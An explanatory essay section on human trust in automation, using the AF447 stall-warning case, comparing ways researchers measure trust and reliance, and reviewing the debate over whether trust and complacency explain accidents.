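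At this point, more trust in the warning could have done harm because its design was at fault. A pilot who took its silence as a good sign would have learned to make the wrong control inputs. Better-calibrated trust would probably have come too late anyway, since the BEA thought that after about 2:12 only an exceptionally determined crew who understood the situation might have recovered.

"Overtrust" may describe how the pilot used the flight director, but not how he responded to the stall warning, which he should have trusted more at 2:10:51 and less a minute later. Overtrust also has little to do with the initial climb. The BEA's statement of causes mentions neither overtrust nor complacency. Fatigue remains possible because investigators could not find out how much the crew had slept in Rio, but they heard no sign of fatigue on the voice recording.

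The BEA also asked whether another crew would have done the same. It studied 13 other incidents in which A330s or similar A340s lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. It found no sign that any of these crews had applied the procedure, but all of the aircraft stayed within their safe limits. The sustained climb was therefore unusual, even though neglecting the procedure was common. A common response can still be a trust problem: if most crews doubt the stall warning, replacing one crew with another will not help, but making the warning more credible might.

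### How researchers measure trust

The A330's recorders stored the pilots' words and control movements, but not where they looked or exactly what the flight director showed them. The BEA recommended recording the position of the flight director's bars and filming the instrument panel. Filming the panel would show more of what pilots saw, but not what they expected.

Researchers can ask people about their trust or infer it from behaviour. Each of the usual measures suits some modes better than others.

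| Measure | Where it is most useful | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Before or after work, and before automation returns to service | The latest outcome, or general attitudes to technology |
| Gaze | Routine monitoring and the minutes before a handover | Workload, layout, and how long a display takes to read |
| Interventions | Handovers, return to service and supervising AI agents | Skill, impatience, and the effort of stepping in |
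| Agreement with advice | Answering alarms and advice | How often the person would have reached the same answer alone |

None of these measures of trust works well in an emergency. Nobody can complete a questionnaire during one, and people may look at or follow whatever is in front of them, even if they don't trust it, because they have no time to find anything else. The best available evidence is usually a measure of trust taken beforehand, combined with a recording of what the person did.

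The measures often give different results because they measure different things. A questionnaire measures a person's attitude, while whether the person intervenes depends on both that attitude and the trust threshold. If a pilot switches the automation off for landing because the threshold has risen, counting her interventions would suggest that her trust had collapsed, but a questionnaire would show no change. Gaze and questionnaire ratings also differed in the US Army experiment on handoffs.

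Different questionnaires can also give conflicting results. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI, which gives reasons for its output), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the UK to judge an AI system's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Some participants first learned that slightly blurring or rotating a photograph could greatly change the system's answer. After statistical adjustment for differences between participants, this information affected ratings of individual cases but not scores on a 30-item questionnaire about the system as a whole. A general questionnaire may therefore miss changes in trust that matter in a particular mode.

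Participants' ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy were also almost interchangeable, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.93. Ventura and colleagues regard this as a sign that people cannot easily tell the concepts apart. This is a more serious problem for researchers who define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable than for those who define it as an expectation, because a person's expectation of a system should be close to her estimate of its accuracy.

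Calibration scores can also change when trust does not. In this study, the set of cases that people saw explained about 6 per cent of the variation in their trust ratings, but about 31 per cent of the variation in how far those ratings were from the AI's actual performance. Ventura and colleagues infer that participants noticed differences in the AI's performance. But someone who notices no difference and rates every case at 70 will be 10 points out if the AI is right 60 per cent of the time, and 30 points out if it is right 40 per cent of the time.

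### When reliance passes for trust

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) points out that researchers treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as different concepts but measure them in largely the same way. For example, researchers may count how often people agree with an AI system and call the result either calibrated trust or appropriate reliance.

How often a person agrees with an automated system can be a poor measure even of reliance. Suppose a doctor and an AI system answer the same yes-or-no questions, each is right 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree in 82 per cent of cases (both right in 81 per cent, both wrong in 1 per cent), even if the doctor never sees the AI's answers. Researchers can avoid this problem by recording the doctor's answer before she sees the AI's, then counting how often she changes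 it when the AI disagrees. But the veterinary radiologists who had to answer first became less likely to agree with the AI, so this method can alter the behaviour it measures.

Benk and Sokol object more broadly that we can't say whether trust is calibrated without knowing what counts as a correct answer, and many real decisions have no agreed standard. In their example, a hiker follows an AI system's correct advice about which path is shorter, then slips in a storm because the path has no shelter. They argue that asking whether she should have trusted the system hides the harder question of what she was trying to achieve.

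The test above works for the hiker because the investigator has to ask what she relied on the system for. The system could find a short path, but she used it to choose a safe one. The objection is stronger for open-ended work, such as asking an AI agent to improve a company's strategy. If nobody can say what the agent should have produced, the investigator cannot answer the test's first question, which is what the agent was able to do. Calibration is more useful for a stall warning than for such an agent, because investigators can work out when the warning should have sounded.

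### Do trust and complacency explain accidents?

Some researchers doubt that these concepts explain anything. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) used complacency as their main example of a "folk model", an everyday idea that passes for a scientific explanation. They argued that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that no evidence could prove them wrong, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. They wanted researchers to focus less on uncertain states of mind and more on how people perform.

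In 2008 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied that a large body of experiments supports the concepts of trust, mental workload and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on). They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physical signs and people's own reports, and can separate them from performance. They also rejected the charge that no evidence could count against these concepts.

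The objection about labels holds for many accident reports. If the only evidence that a crew were complacent is that they missed a fault, complacency cannot explain why they missed it. The examples Aerossurance collected also support the complaint about overuse. Investigators and others have applied "complacency" to a police helicopter crew who kept flying as conditions deteriorated, a pilot's miscalculation of take-off performance, and an organisation's approach to parachuting safety. Some reports never define the word. These events have little in common, and trust in automation may have played no part in any of them.

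Laboratory experiments can test complacency as an explanation, despite the claim that no evidence could count against it. Parasuraman's gauge-monitoring experiments could have shown that constant reliability made no difference to monitoring, and one result surprised the experimenters. A similar test supported trust as an explanation. Körber, Baseler and Bengler changed drivers' trust before measuring its effect on where the drivers looked, so the explanation was not circular.

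The 2008 reply is weaker where researchers infer trust from reliance alone. If they score a driver as trusting because she did not intervene, they cannot then use her trust to explain why she did not. Benk and Sokol were still criticising this practice 18 years later.

Dekker and Hollnagel recommend describing performance, which is a good way to start an investigation. "He raised the nose while the stall warning sounded" is more informative than "he lost awareness". But performance alone may not be enough to identify the right remedy. Two drivers may both look at a stationary car and fail to brake, one because she misjudged the distance and the other because she expected her car to stop by itself. Recordings of their eyes and feet could look the same, but only the second driver needs to learn what her car cannot do.

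Trust is a defensible explanation for a failure when there is separate evidence of what the person expected. "Complacency" is harder to defend in an accident report because it implies blame and is usually less informative than a plain description. An investigator can instead write that the operator checked every ten minutes, that her other work left time to check every two, and that she had told a colleague the system never failed.
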